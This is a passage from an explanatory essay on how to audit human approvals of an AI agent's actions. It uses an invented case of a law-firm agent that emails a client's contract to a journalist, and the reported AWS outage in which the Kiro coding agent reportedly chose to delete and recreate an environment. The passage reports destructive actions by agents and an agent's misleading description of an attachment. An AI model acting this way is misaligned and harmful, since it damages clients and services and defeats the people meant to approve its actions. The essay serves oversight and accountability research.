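| California privacy regulations | No field, but the reviewer needs knowledge and authority | No field | No field, but the reviewer must analyze the output and other relevant information | No field |

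## Using the record after something has gone wrong

The law mostly governs which records a firm must keep, and somebody still has to interpret them when the client complains in September. The firm will probably cite its statement that "a person approves every external email". An investigator has to check whether that was true in March, then find out how the client's contract reached a journalist and who was responsible.

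### Turning the statement into a checkable claim

Nobody can check the statement as it stands, because it gives no period, no test of what counts as approval and no records to look at. Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone examines the evidence:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the firm's agent |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
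| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish that one email broke the policy. Supported if they cover every email and each one complied. Otherwise undecidable. |

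Zhao adapted this from professional auditing. Before auditors accept certain kinds of work, they ask whether they have suitable criteria to judge it by and whether they will be able to get the evidence.

Zhao made up the case and its records for teaching. No agent ran, and Zhao did not test the method. The case shows how the reasoning works, but not how often a real firm's records would be good enough for this method.

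Deciding what counts as approval before reading the record stops the firm from adjusting the rule afterward. A manager who had already seen the record of the press email might insist that "approves" had always meant any click in the chat window.

The checkable claim is also narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, so it wouldn't cover an email with the contract's text pasted into the body. It counts an email as approved if a person approved it as part of a batch. Even with a favorable verdict on this claim, the firm couldn't honestly advertise that a person approves every external email.

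### Five states of the evidence

Zhao tests the March claim against five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, but no records of emails | March claim undecidable |
| B | Three matching records for the email of 4 March | This email complied |
| C | A click and a delivery for the press email, but no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
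| D | A third email with no grant in any surviving record, and an hour missing from the server's log | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A fourth email that appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's | Undecidable for this email |

The settings in state A included an approval step but let the agent email any address, although its task involved only one outside law firm. A limit on recipients would have blocked the press email. But the settings show only what the agent could do, so they can't settle the claim about its actions in March.

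State B is the only favorable finding. The authorization server, the agent and the gateway each recorded the same recipient and attachment, and the approval came before the delivery. To support a claim about the whole month, the investigator would have to repeat the comparison for each of that month's other deliveries.

The verdict in state C depends on the server's log being complete. Zhao requires the log to be complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved a grant for the press email, since otherwise the firm might have lost the entry.

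In State D, that condition fails. Someone may have approved a grant for the third email during the missing hour, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and stating that it would have shown whether anyone approved the grant.

The missing hour could also affect the verdict on the press email, depending on when it fell. P-7 requires approval before sending, so a gap after 15:40 on 6 March would make no difference. If the gap was that morning, Alvarez might have approved a grant then, and the verdict would change from a violation to undecidable.

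The fourth email, in state E, has no grant either. But a person may have sent it from the same account, and the claim covers only emails the agent sent.

### Why one exception is enough

Suppose the agent sent 40 of these emails in March. The investigator matches 39 to approved grants and establishes that the press email had none. The claim was about every email, so this one makes it false, whatever the investigator learns about the other 39. Zhao proves this assuming that the gateway's and server's logs are accurate and that the team running the agent can't alter them.

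The claim is much harder to support. If the firm has lost the records for one of the 40 emails, the investigator can't tell whether the claim is true, although the other 39 match. Even 40 matches aren't enough if the agent could have sent another email by a route that nobody else recorded. To rule that out, the investigator needs a record written by something other than the agent, such as a gateway that every external email must pass through.

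Loosening P-7 to count a click in the chat window, as the firm might argue it should, still wouldn't give the firm a supported claim, because only the agent's own interface recorded the click. Zhao shows that when the party under examination is the only one to record the approvals, no reliable rule can return "supported".

The verdict also doesn't show how many emails were unauthorized, since a firm gets "contradicted" whether the number is 1 or 39 out of 40. Zhao leaves out materiality, the auditors' term for whether an error is large enough to matter, so an investigator should report the numbers of violations and undecidable emails along with the verdict.

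### The order of the inquiry

The client can learn from a contradicted claim that the firm broke its own policy, but not how the contract got out. To find that out, the investigator should first establish what happened, then look at the pressures on the approver before deciding who was at fault. The firm should suspend automatic deletion as soon as the complaint arrives, to preserve the evidence.

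Suppose the firm had kept a complete record and Alvarez had approved the press email through the authorization server. With the same invented values as before, the inquiry would go like this:

1. What happened? At 15:40:09 the mail gateway accepted a message to press@example.net. The attachment's hash matches the client's contract.
2. What did the person approve? Alvarez approved a grant for that recipient and that file.
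3. Do the two match? They do, so the agent did what Alvarez had approved. If the hashes had differed, the investigator would turn to the software, and how carefully Alvarez had read the request would matter much less.
4. What did the approver see? The card gave the recipient's address and the agent's description, "The approved press release". Alvarez could have opened the file with one click but didn't open it on that screen.
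5. Under what conditions? Alvarez decided in seven seconds, with 34 other requests waiting and 112 decisions already made that session. The request expired at 16:00, the target was 40 decisions an hour, and Alvarez was covering for a sick colleague.
6. Who set those conditions? A manager set the target and assigned Alvarez the colleague's work. A developer put the agent's description on the card. Someone also wrote a policy that let Alvarez approve an email from a run that Alvarez had started.

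The inquiry's next step depends on the answer to the third question, so that question should come before any interview about what Alvarez was thinking. People asked to explain a decision may start defending it, even when the software did something they never approved.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* follows an agent's action from the permission behind it through to recovery (how the organization repairs the damage) and contestation (how an affected person can challenge the action). It reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents and found a clear account of monitoring in 37, of recovery in two and of contestation in one. The researchers picked the documents by hand and could judge only what was public, so they may have missed procedures that companies don't publish.

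The client doesn't need the firm's whole log, which would expose other clients' business. According to the same paper, an affected outsider may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organization responsible and a way to get it corrected. The firm could give the client the entry for the press email, the policy it applied, and the name of someone authorized to ask the journalist to delete the file.

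### Blaming the nearest person

An investigator who stopped at the second question would have only Alvarez's name. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can then take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

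One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly show the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

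The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, also had misleading information. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot stopped working. One pilot raised the nose of the plane instead of lowering it. When the angle became extreme, the stall warning stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

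Elish also mentions that in 2015 Tesla proposed requiring drivers to approve an automatic lane change, before the car made it, by using the turn signal. A driver who signaled out of habit would leave the same kind of evidence as Alvarez's click.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The New York Times blamed the computer in a headline. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also couldn't have known about the malfunction except from patients who reported pain. If a firm names a culprit on the first day, its employee has no chance to be cleared by an investigation first.

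Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often people blame operators unfairly. But AI agents do create the conditions for unfair blame. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell users to review and double-check, but give them almost none of the tools they need to do it well.

### The case for naming someone

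However, there is a good argument for a firm naming one person as the approver. That person knows it is their job to stop a bad action, and colleagues know whom to ask. If five people share the task and none of them is named, each can assume another has checked. People can also take more care when they expect to explain their decisions, although experiments on this gave mixed results.

For decades, US aviation rules have given one pilot on each flight the final say over how the aircraft operates and direct responsibility for it. Elish treats this as a problem because software and its designers now share control of the flight, while the responsibility has stayed with the pilot. But Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society.

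The aviation rule gives the pilot both authority and responsibility, but many approvers get only the responsibility. It is fair to hold Alvarez responsible for a sign-off if Alvarez could have rejected the email, or delayed it until the next day, without getting into trouble. If a manager would have overruled a rejection and complained about a delay, Alvarez's name on the approval is mostly a convenience for the firm.

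The fields for workload and information help an investigator tell these situations apart. In each row below, Alvarez approves the press email after seven seconds without opening the file:

| What else the record shows | Who has the most to explain |
|---|---|
| Two requests waiting, no deadline, and a line on the card reading "No consent from this client on file" | Alvarez, who had the time and the information |
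| 200 requests waiting and a target of 200 decisions an hour | The manager who set the target, which allowed 18 seconds for each decision |
| Two requests waiting, but no recipient on the card | The developer who designed the card, and whoever accepted the design |
| Two requests waiting, and a card that presented "approved press release" as a checked fact | The developer who let the agent's description pass as verified |

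With only a name and a time, an investigator couldn't distinguish any of these, and Alvarez would probably get the blame in all four.

The fuller record for the press email is less clear-cut. A target of 40 decisions an hour allows 90 seconds for each. If the other 34 requests also expired at 16:00, Alvarez had about 20 minutes for 35 decisions, or 34 seconds each. Neither is long enough to read a ten-page contract, and the manager should have to answer for that. But Alvarez took only seven seconds, and 34 would have been enough to open the file and notice that it wasn't a press release.

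Comparing Alvarez with colleagues who work under the same target would help here. If nearly all of them decide in under ten seconds and miss most of the planted tests, replacing Alvarez will change very little. If they open their attachments and catch the tests, the target is a weaker excuse for Alvarez.

### Amazon's outages

Outsiders can settle little without such a record, as a dispute over an outage at Amazon shows. In December 2025, an AI coding agent called Kiro was involved in a service interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times reported the interruption in early 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

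| | Financial Times report | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours | An "extremely limited" interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| The cause | Engineers let the tool make changes without oversight | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls |
| Other events | At least one more outage involving AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

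The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeated the detail about deleting the environment. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* attributed the Financial Times' information to four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and said AWS had written an internal report on the cause but never published it.

Nobody disputes that the service was interrupted, that somebody had given a role the wrong permissions, or that Amazon afterward made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved, but according to Gizmodo it called this a "coincidence" because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but in this case an AI agent did.

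These explanations are compatible. The wrong permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent's choice, if the newspaper's sources are right, caused it. "User error" covers only the permissions. It also doesn't specify whether Amazon meant the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the role.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not require peer review until after the incidents. If so, the engineers didn't bypass a second sign-off, because AWS hadn't required one. An investigator would want to know whether an engineer approved the deletion itself or had given Kiro a broader permission earlier, and what the screen showed at the time, but Amazon's statement doesn't include this information.

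The statement also doesn't mention any pressure to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were closely tracking adoption. An inquiry into who set the conditions should cover this goal, although the report doesn't show that it influenced these engineers.

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon said only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let an engineering team's error have too broad an impact.

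The engineer acted on the bad advice, but somebody else may have been responsible for keeping the wiki up to date. A snapshot of the engineer's screen would show whether the tool had named the page it relied on and how old that page was.

It is also unclear what Amazon changed afterward. Fortune (2026) described reports that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. As NDTV describes it, the reset wasn't limited to AI-assisted changes, so it may not contradict the denial.

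PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objected that extra sign-offs add to the workload of a greatly reduced staff. Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. If the remaining engineers get more changes to review and no more time, the new reviews could become rubber stamps too, and an investigator could detect this only from a record of the reviewers' workload.

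### The incentive not to record pressure

Records of the pressure on reviewers can hurt the organization that keeps them. Federal investigators learned from Bank of America's performance reviews that it expected 49 affidavits an hour. Because Cigna had kept count, reporters could calculate that its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. If the client sues over the press email, its lawyers could ask for the queue length, the target and the manager's emails, and use them to argue that the firm made careful review impossible.

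A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm to store only the approver's name, the decision and the hash. Deleting the workload data after a complaint would be an obvious legal risk, which the firm could avoid by never collecting the data. The firm would then hold strong evidence against Alvarez and very little against itself, and Alvarez could end up in a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it.

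Little direct evidence shows how often firms leave out these fields for legal reasons. Many probably leave them out because the software they bought doesn't record them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research in which record-keeping for accountability met resistance inside organizations and raised concerns about surveillance, so both managers and approvers may object to the fields.

In the nearest recent example, a document for Amazon's March meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions, reports that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. That person may have wanted to avoid an awkward admission, or may have been correcting a mistake, since Amazon maintains that AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents. A record of who made the edit and why would help show which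 explanation is right.

Zhao's verdicts create a similar incentive. If the firm had lost the server's log for 6 March, the finding on the press email would have improved from "violation" to "undecidable". Reporting the lost log as a separate failure reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Zhao raises for discussion the question of who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened.

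The client can answer that question in its contract. The contract could treat an email without a surviving grant as unapproved, and bar the firm from arguing that an approver had enough time unless the firm produces the workload data. The firm would then face the same consequences for an undecidable email as for a violation.

Firms also benefit from keeping the data, especially if they give their approvers enough time and can use the data to prove it. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed. Cigna's records of its denial letters helped it defeat a challenge by three plaintiffs.

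That benefit won't persuade a manager whose own target is the problem, so managers who set targets shouldn't decide which fields the firm records. Approvers could also have the right to a copy of the workload data for their own decisions. Alvarez then wouldn't have to rely on the firm to produce it.
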